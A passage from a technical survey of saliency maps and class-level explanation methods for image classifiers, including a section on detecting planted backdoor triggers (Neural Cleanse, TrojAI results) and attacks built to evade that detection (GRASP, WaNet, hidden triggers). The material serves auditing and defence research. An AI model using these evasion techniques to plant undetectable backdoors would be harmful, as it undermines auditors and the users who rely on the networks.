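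Patterns found on clean networks also worked on poisoned networks, but patterns from poisoned networks did not work on clean ones. This makes sense because a poisoned network still learns the ordinary features of each class, while a clean network was never trained on the trigger. An auditor who has a second network trained on trusted data can therefore test patterns on both networks and treat a tiny pattern that works on only one as suspicious. This comparison would miss a natural shortcut that both networks had learned from similar data.

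In some cases, trigger-like patterns appeared in several places. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that networks may learn similar patterns from natural images. A simpler explanation is that convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, so they respond to a trigger even when it has moved. The search takes its colours from the canvas, so it can recover only triggers that canvas pixels can approximate.

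Akhtar and Jalwana tested their input-agnostic maps on three poisoned VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet. One network predicted "castle" for any image with a Nike logo, and its maps for "castle" showed visible traces of the logo. However, they knew what to look for, and for this experiment they report no detection rates and no "castle" maps from a clean network for comparison. The result therefore doesn't show how often an auditor would spot a trigger.

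Planted triggers are also easier to find than most shortcuts, because an attacker trains the network until the trigger overrides everything else in the image. A natural shortcut may change the prediction only when the network is otherwise uncertain, so a search for patterns that work on almost any background could miss it.

### Flagging a class by the size of its trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to decide whether a network contains a trigger without judging pictures by eye. For each class $y$, it searches for a mask $m$ and colours $\Delta$ that minimise

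$$\ell\big(y,\, f((1-m)*x + m*\Delta)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

over clean images $x$, where $\ell$ is the classification loss. This resembles the search on a canvas, except that the colours are free. The method adjusts $\lambda$ so that more than 99% of the images change to class $y$, and then compares the sizes of the masks. Zhao and colleagues fix the size of a pattern and measure how many images it converts, whereas Neural Cleanse fixes the conversion rate and measures the size.

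If a planted trigger of 16 pixels converts every image, the smallest mask for its class can't be much larger than 16 pixels. Other classes usually need much larger masks. To decide whether a mask of size $s_y$ is abnormally small, the method computes an anomaly index:

$$\frac{|s_y - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. For example, if the median size is 60 and the MAD is 10, a class with a mask of size 15 has an index of $45/14.826$, or 3.0. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

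All six poisoned networks in the study had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The method was less accurate at recovering the triggers than at detecting the poisoned networks. The table compares mask sizes.

| Network | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
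| Faces, square designed to excite chosen neurons | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark designed to excite chosen neurons | 3,598 | 574 |

In the last two networks, the method identified the right class, but the trigger it recovered differed from the planted one in both location and appearance. An auditor can therefore trust the flagged class more than the recovered trigger.

The method also flagged 23 classes that had no planted trigger in the network that recognizes 1,283 people. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 classes would fall this far below the median by chance. The clean version of the network had no such class, so chance may not be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues consider the false alarms useful because these classes are easier to attack than the rest.

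The comparison between classes also can't work for a network with only two classes, since neither can be an outlier. On traffic signs, it failed when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, or when more than eight of the 43 classes had triggers. If several triggers lead to the same class, one run recovers only one of them.

### How trigger recovery fares now

The largest test so far comes from a US intelligence research programme, which had teams detect poisoned networks they had not seen before. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger recovery arguably the programme's most successful approach. In the image classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best team using it reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but another team scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of the four rounds. For networks that locate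 objects in images, the best AUCs were 0.96 and 0.93.

Many false alarms came from clean networks that also have small, effective patterns. The report calls these patterns "natural" triggers and gives the example of a network that associates cows with grass. Zhao and colleagues had already pointed out that their patterns from clean networks could serve as triggers. A natural trigger may be the kind of shortcut an auditor is looking for, or it may be ordinary evidence, such as the head of a fish.

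One of the programme's tools, Ex-Ray, tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a recovered trigger makes the network classify images of class V as class T. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes, such that exchanging their activations makes the network classify V as T and T as V. It then finds the neurons that distinguish images of V with the trigger from those without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of ordinary differences between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%. The check can't detect shortcuts, though, because the network learns them from the training data as ordinary differences between the classes.

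Attackers have also adapted to these searches. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called GRASP, which makes the network's output change less around images with the trigger, so a search that follows gradients is less likely to find the trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that newer attacks hide the trigger among ordinary features of the original class, and that imprecise searches then recover those features instead. The paper also notes that a recovered trigger can help repair a network without resembling the planted one. When the target class was known, retraining the network to ignore a trigger reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%, even with randomly generated images in place of the trigger. A successful repair is therefore poor evidence that the recovered pattern matches the planted trigger.

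Some triggers are not fixed patterns. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) describes one attack that makes a different invisible change to each image and another, WaNet, that slightly warps the image. No single set of pixels represents either trigger. The UNICORN method addresses part of this problem by learning a transformation of the image along with the mask and the colours. Reese and colleagues report that its recovered triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average.

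For faint triggers, *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) drops the mask and searches for a change of at most 4/255 to each pixel value. It does this for every class of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. In effect, it searches for a universal adversarial perturbation aimed at each class. Clean networks are vulnerable to such perturbations too, so finding one does not prove that the network is poisoned. The auditor has to show that the perturbation works much better for one class than for the others, or than on a clean network.

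Shortcuts that cover the whole image are also hard to find, because Neural Cleanse and the search on a canvas both penalise large patterns. If a network recognises a hospital by the overall brightness of its X-rays, the smallest effective pattern for the class associated with that hospital may be no smaller than for any other class, so the class would not stand out. Averaging aligned saliency maps or comparing rankings, as in OSCAR, suits such shortcuts better because neither favours small patterns.

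## Comparison with gradient and perturbation maps of single inputs

Class-level patterns take more data and computation than a saliency map of one input, and they explain how the network treats a class rather than a single input. The table compares a single-input map with the two main kinds of class-level pattern.

| | Map of one input | Average of many maps | Pattern found by a search |
|---|---|---|---|
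| Question | What affected the score for this input? | What usually affects the score for this class? | What is enough to produce this class on other images? |
| Access to the network | Derivatives for a gradient map, outputs alone for a perturbation map | The same | Derivatives with respect to the pixels |
| Data | The input itself | Many examples of the class, in a shared coordinate frame | Images of other classes, and usually some canvases |
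| Typical error | Highlights whatever is prominent in the image | Blurs evidence that changes position | Finds something effective that real images lack |

An auditor who can submit images to a network but can't see its weights can still make perturbation maps and average them. The auditor can't run the published searches, because they need derivatives.

The methods also differ widely in computing time. *Learn to Rank* (2026) lists run times of 0.019 seconds for Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, and 0.742 seconds for Ablation-CAM, a perturbation method. If these are times per map, 1,000 maps take about 19 seconds with Grad-CAM++ and 12 minutes with Ablation-CAM. Searching for a class-level pattern takes longer. Zhao and colleagues go through a fifth of the test images five times for each canvas. With five canvases, this takes about 45,000 forward and backward passes per class on CIFAR-10,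 and about 250,000 on ImageNet if they used the standard 50,000 validation images. Akhtar and Jalwana compute 166,400 gradients for one input-agnostic map, not counting a second stage that cleans the map.

Averaging single-input maps takes little compute, but a person would need almost three hours to look at 1,000 maps one by one, at ten seconds each. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* calls it infeasible to find recurring patterns this way.

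### Why a gradient can differ from the class signal

People often take a gradient map for a picture of the evidence, but the two can differ even in a linear model. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with two features. Each input is the sum of a signal, which depends on the quantity $y$ that the model should output, and a distractor, which varies independently of $y$:

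$$x = y\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first feature is then $y + \varepsilon$ and the second is $\varepsilon$. One can think of the first as the brightness of the lungs in an X-ray, which depends on both disease and exposure, and of the second as the brightness of an empty corner, which depends only on exposure. The model recovers $y$ by subtracting the second feature from the first, so its weights are $w = (1, -1)$:

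$$w^T x = (y + \varepsilon) - \varepsilon = y$$

The gradient of the output is $(1, -1)$ for every input, so a saliency map of absolute values would give the two features equal importance, although the second contains no information about $y$.

| Signal $y$ | Distractor $\varepsilon$ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
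| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Feature 2 is 1 in half of the inputs with a positive output and in half of those with a negative output.

To recover the signal direction from data, Kindermans and colleagues look for a vector $a$ such that $a$ times the output accounts for everything in the input that varies linearly with the output. The remainder, $x - ay$, must then have zero covariance with $y$:

$$\mathrm{cov}[x, y] - a\,\sigma_y^2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

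The first feature's covariance with $y$ is $\sigma_y^2$, because $\varepsilon$ varies independently of $y$, and the second feature's is 0. This gives $a = (1, 0)$, the true signal direction. The table gives the same answer, because the output times feature 1 averages 1, the output times feature 2 averages 0, and the variance of the output is 1.

The weights depend largely on the distractor, because the model has to cancel it. If the distractor pointed along $(1, 0.5)$, the weights would be $(1, -2)$, and the uninformative feature would have twice the weight of the informative one in absolute value. The linear model in the Alzheimer's study, whose weights covered most of the grey matter before smoothing, may have had the same problem.

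Deriving a pattern from many inputs does not necessarily fix this. The gradient is the same for every input in the example, so the average gradient is also $(1, -1)$. A search on a canvas can also fail. If the canvas is the second input in the table, $(0, -1)$, copying only its second feature onto the two inputs with $y = -1$ raises their average output from −1 to 0, and copying only its first feature has the same effect.

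Whether the second feature belongs in the pattern depends on what the auditor wants to find out. The model uses the feature, so a scanner that changed the brightness of the corner would change the output, and an auditor concerned about new equipment should know about it. But an auditor looking for shortcuts might conclude that the network diagnoses pneumonia from an empty corner, when it only uses the corner to correct for exposure.

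The covariance pattern has the opposite weakness, since it includes features that vary with the output even if the network ignores them. Suppose a third feature is a copy of $y$ and has a weight of 0. Its entry in the covariance pattern is 1. Multiplying the weights by the pattern removes both kinds of error:

$$(1, -1, 0) \odot (1, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0)$$

Kindermans and colleagues propose two methods that explain single inputs using patterns learned from half of ImageNet's training images. For every neuron, PatternAttribution keeps only the feature that is both used and informative. PatternNet computes a gradient in the usual way but replaces each neuron's weights with its pattern. Learning the patterns for VGG-16 took three to four hours on four graphics cards, after which each explanation takes about as much computation as a gradient.

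The example seems to carry over to real networks, at least partly. In the higher layers of VGG-16, the direction of a neuron's weights captured hardly more of its signal than a random direction, while the learned patterns captured much more. However, the simple covariance formula did poorly at ranking the patches of a photograph. When the researchers erased the top-ranked patches first, the network's confidence fell more slowly than with a ranking based on the weights. The best ranking came from a version that learns separate patterns for inputs that activate a neuron and inputs that don't. An auditor therefore has little reason to expect a plain covariance between pixels and class score to work for a deep network.

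### Do single-input maps depend on the network?

Akhtar and Jalwana make a stronger case against single-input maps, arguing that these maps depend only weakly on the network. A network behaves like different functions in different regions of its input space. They call a saliency method weakly dependent on the network if it gives nearly the same map for two inputs from separate regions, even though the network treats them differently. In their example, a picture of a panda on a chair and one of a queen on a throne may get similar maps if their outlines are similar, even though the network's outputs differ.

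They then point out that a saliency method usually takes the label as given and looks for the pixels that support it. A perfect map for "panda" would mark the panda, but this would also be the right map for an ideal classifier that always recognises pandas. A method designed to produce perfect maps may therefore explain the ideal classifier instead of the real one. They think this is why methods designed for very precise maps fail randomisation tests more often.

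The example of the panda and the queen only weakly supports this conclusion. A map shows where the evidence is in the image but doesn't identify it. If the network recognises both the panda and the queen by their bodies, two similar outlines are correct. The second part of the argument applies mainly to researchers who judge maps by how neatly they cover the object. A plain gradient is computed from the derivatives of the real network, so it cannot describe an ideal network instead.

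Akhtar and Jalwana report no experiment that tests the claim. A test has to keep the input fixed and change the network, for example by randomising its weights. When Adebayo and colleagues did this, plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so the claim can't be true of every method. But a random network is an extreme comparison, because an auditor needs to distinguish between two trained networks, one of which relies on a shortcut.

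Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on half of the photographs of each animal, and in the third it appeared on none. The networks trained on the first set evidently used the watermark, since their AUC was 0.923 on similar photographs but 0.790 on photographs where the watermark was uninformative. For networks trained on the second set, the two figures were 0.887 and 0.886.

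The saliency maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues divided the average saliency in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, for five methods including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while the training set explained at most 3%. Even networks trained without watermarks produced maps that highlighted them, and the maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

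Combining the maps did not help either. Clark and colleagues computed the direction in which the maps varied most across all the watermarked test images, which is one way to extract a shared pattern. The watermark was clearly visible in this pattern for all three kinds of network, so an auditor would suspect a shortcut even in networks that did not have one.

Some of the saliency on the watermark may be legitimate. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had them, so the watermark affected their outputs. A network trained on the second set may need to detect the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath, just as the linear model subtracts its distractor. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, so their ratio would miss a difference in sign between networks. But they found much less saliency on the watermark when smaller numbers encoded brighter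 pixels, and the choice of encoding has nothing to do with what a network has learned.

The horse photographs studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues are a partial counterexample, because LRP highlighted the source tag for one classifier and the horse and rider for the other. However, those two classifiers were of very different kinds, whereas the networks in the watermark study differed only in their training data. In both studies, the convincing evidence of a shortcut came from changing the images and observing the predictions. Akhtar and Jalwana's claim therefore seems roughly right for several popular methods but wrong in general. Their maps would need to pass the same watermark test before an auditor could assume that input-agnostic maps do better.

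### Pasting Grad-CAM regions onto other images

Zhao and colleagues compared their patterns with single-input maps. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they took a photograph that the network classified correctly with high confidence and used Grad-CAM to find the most important 10% of it. They pasted this region onto the test images of all other classes and calculated its predictive power in the same way as for their own patterns. They describe the average predictive power of these regions as considerably low, but show it only in a chart. Their own patterns of the same size averaged 0.936.

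They conclude that single-input maps may not represent well what a network has learned about a class. They also call the comparison not quite fair, because Grad-CAM is meant to explain the photograph it is applied to. The comparison also favours the search because its patterns were optimised for exactly this task, and each was the best of five canvases. The pattern size favours the search too, since its patterns do much worse when they are smaller.

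The shape of the regions matters too. In a ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 cells for a standard photograph, so 10% of the image corresponds to about five cells. These usually form one or two patches, and most of the other object stays visible around them. The search can spread the same 10%, about 5,000 pixels, over the whole picture and cover parts of the background that support another class. Some of its advantage may come from hiding that evidence.

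A fairer test would start with Grad-CAM regions from many photographs of the class, select the best region on one set of backgrounds and score it on another, and use the same procedure for the search. Pasting everything onto plain grey as well as onto photographs would show how much of the effect comes from covering other objects. The test should also measure how far the class probability falls when the Grad-CAM region is covered in its own photograph, which is the task Grad-CAM was designed for. The same measurement could be made for the pixels that the search selected from its canvas. If the search did better in the pasting test and Grad-CAM in the covering test, each method would be succeeding at the task it was designed for.

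Zhao and colleagues also used Grad-CAM on images with one of their patterns attached, such as the one for "tench". The highlighted area moved to the pattern, especially to the parts with clear shapes. This is expected when the pattern has changed the prediction, but combining the two tools is still useful because the map can indicate which part of a large pattern caused the change.

### When maps for different classes look alike

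A doctor who wants to know why a network chose pneumonia over fluid around the lung can compute a saliency map for each class on the same X-ray, but the two maps are often nearly the same. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how often this happens. For each photograph, they mapped the network's top two classes and calculated the share of the 5% most salient pixels that the two maps had in common. A saliency method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. The table gives the results for ImageNet.

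| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The five existing methods failed in ten of 20 cases, and each failed on at least one network. The test is lenient, since two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only 5%. The good results for DenseNet also depended on the layer, because only Score-CAM and CASE passed when Williamson and colleagues took the maps from the network's last normalisation layer instead of its last convolutional layer.

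Still, a high overlap is not always an error. The second choice is often similar to the first, and the network may well use the same features for a tiger shark and a great white shark. The test can't distinguish such shared features from a method that ignores the class.

Part of the explanation is that most methods explain class scores, which can share a large component, as they did for the three kinds of elephant. Suppose the gradient of each score is the sum of a shared part $g$ and a part $h_c$ specific to the class. If $g$ is large, all the maps resemble $g$. The gradient of the log-probability does not contain it:

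$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = (g + h_c) - \sum_k P_k\,(g + h_k) = h_c - \sum_k P_k h_k$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. Explaining probabilities instead of scores would thus seem to solve the problem, but this gradient approaches zero when the network is nearly certain of its answer. Several newer methods therefore use scores and bring in the other classes separately.

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, compare the maps of several classes at every pixel. If $H_k$ is the map for class $k$, the weight of class $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$ is

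$$M_c(i,j) = \frac{\exp\big(H_c(i,j)/0.1\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big(H_k(i,j)/0.1\big)}$$

The method multiplies each pixel in a class's map by a weight that depends on how its value compares with the same pixel's values in the other classes' maps. It sets the pixel to zero unless the weight is more than 0.01 above what it would be if all the maps were equal. With two classes, a pixel with a value of 0.8 in both maps has a weight of 0.5 and is set to zero. A pixel with 0.8 in one map and 0.6 in the other has a weight of 0.88 in the first, which reduces its value there to 0.70. With four classes, a pixel that matters equally to two of them and little to the others stays in both of their maps, so the method can still show features that related classes share. For a coffee mug and a beer glass, the ordinary maps were nearly identical, while the new ones emphasised the handle for the mug and the shape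 for the glass.

For the main test, Walter and colleagues arranged ImageNet photographs in two-by-two grids and measured how much of each class's saliency fell on the photograph of that class. They also used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. The table shows the share of saliency in the right place before and after the correction.

| Method | Grid, ResNet-50 | Grid, vision transformer | COCO, ResNet-50 |
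|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.15 → 0.18 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 → 0.89 | 0.27 → 0.54 | 0.15 → 0.22 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.38 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.26 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.33 → 0.45 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.36 → 0.50 | 0.13 → 0.15 |

The gains on the grids are large, but the grids suit the method unusually well because each photograph has its own quarter of the grid and the researchers specified which classes to compare. On everyday scenes, the gains are between 0.02 and 0.07. A user who doesn't know which classes to compare can take the most probable ones plus the least probable one, but the table does not show how well that works.

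It is less clear whether the corrected maps are better at showing what the network relies on. In another test, Walter and colleagues started with a blurred image and restored the most salient pixels first, to see how quickly the network recovered its prediction. The correction improved the scores for ResNet-50 by 0.01 or 0.02, but most scores for the vision transformer stayed the same or fell. For guided Grad-CAM on a ConvNeXt, one score fell from 0.81 to 0.53. Walter and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the test, which gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object. This is plausible, but it also means the distinguishing features are often not enough for the network to recognise the object.

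Some individual examples are more encouraging. In a photograph of a cougar, the corrected maps separated the evidence for "cougar" from the evidence for "lynx", as intended. Removing the pixels that ordinary guided backpropagation highlighted for "lynx" lowered the probability of "cougar" from 0.99 to 0. Removing the pixels in the corrected map for "lynx" lowered it only to 0.88, while removing those in the corrected map for "cougar" still lowered it to 0.

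The current version of the paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, extends the comparison to 18 saliency methods and seven kinds of network, and reports up to twofold improvements.

CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues, works on the gradients inside the network. It first uses a set of validation images to find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class. It then averages their gradients at a late layer to get $\bar\gamma$, and removes from the target's gradient $\gamma$ the part that points in the same direction:

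$$\gamma^\perp = \gamma - \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

For example, if $\gamma = (3, 1)$ and $\bar\gamma = (1, 1)$, the result is $(1, -1)$. The second feature supports the target class, but it supports the confused classes relatively more, so it counts against the target. The final map leaves out negative totals, as Grad-CAM does.

CASE was the only method to pass the overlap test on all four networks. The test's design made this result likely, because it compares the network's first- and second-ranked classes, and the second will often be among the classes whose influence CASE removes. A separate test hid the most salient 5% of pixels and measured the drop in the network's confidence.

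| | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |

None of the differences between CASE and Grad-CAM is statistically significant. On VGG, Score-CAM and LayerCAM did significantly better than CASE. (The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ here, but its published score of 0.102 is well below CASE's.) CASE therefore makes maps more specific to a class but not noticeably better at finding the pixels that matter most to the prediction. Williamson and colleagues recommend it for explaining what separates one plausible class from another.

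*DiffCAM* (2025) compares the input with a reference group of examples that the user chooses, rather than with other classes. It finds the direction that best separates the input from that group. In its illustration, a student has failed an exam with a reading and a writing part. Methods based on the decision boundary attribute the failure mainly to the writing score, whereas DiffCAM attributes it to the low reading score, because that is where the student differs most from the students who passed. The choice of group matters a great deal. If an X-ray is compared with those of healthy patients from another hospital, the map might highlight differences between the hospitals, whether or not the network used them for its diagnosis.

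All three methods still explain one input at a time, but they need information beyond that input. An auditor who has class-level patterns for two classes could similarly check which features of a single input's map appear in only one of the patterns.

### Unusual cases

Even a faithful class-level pattern can't explain a case that differs from the rest of its class. Suppose the metal token receives 80% of the saliency in five of 1,000 X-rays and none in the others. Its share in the average is

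$$\frac{5 \times 0.8}{1000} = 0.4\%$$

which nobody would notice. The average correctly shows that the network rarely relies on the token, but for those five patients it gives the wrong explanation. Clustering could find them only if the algorithm did not dismiss such a small group as noise.

Errors are often unusual cases of this kind. *Cluster Paths* (2025) compares four saliency methods on photographs of faces. The maps tended to highlight the hair in two photographs that the network classified correctly, but all four methods highlighted mainly the eyes, nose and mouth in two that it misclassified. A pattern built from correct predictions would show hair and would not help explain the errors. Four photographs are too few to establish a rule, but they illustrate why someone investigating a particular mistake should start with a map of that input.

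A single map can't show whether a case is unusual. In practice, a system can store the class-level pattern, compare each new map with it, and refer the least similar cases to a person. This would catch the five X-rays if their maps were faithful, but not errors the network made while relying on the usual evidence.

### What people learn from the maps

An explanation is of little use to an auditor if it doesn't help them predict what the network will do. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people make such predictions in a 2020 online user study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Participants who saw LRP maps of example images learned about some of the features the network was sensitive to, but the maps gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images. The researchers recommended looking beyond explanations of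 single inputs.

The result makes sense because a map of one horse photograph may show that the network responded to the legs, but not whether the classification depends on them or how much they count relative to a saddle. Participants have to work out such rules from a handful of examples. Maps can also make people too trusting. Williamson and colleagues cite HIVE, a 2021 study in which visual explanations increased people's trust even when the network was wrong.

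This is a reason to try class-level patterns, but not evidence that they work better. NormLIME's user study measured only which patterns people preferred. In a test comparable to that of Alqaraawi and colleagues, one group would see single-input maps and another would see class-level patterns. Both groups would have the same amount of time and would predict the network's output for new images. The network should misclassify some of these images, because otherwise participants could do well by just naming the object.
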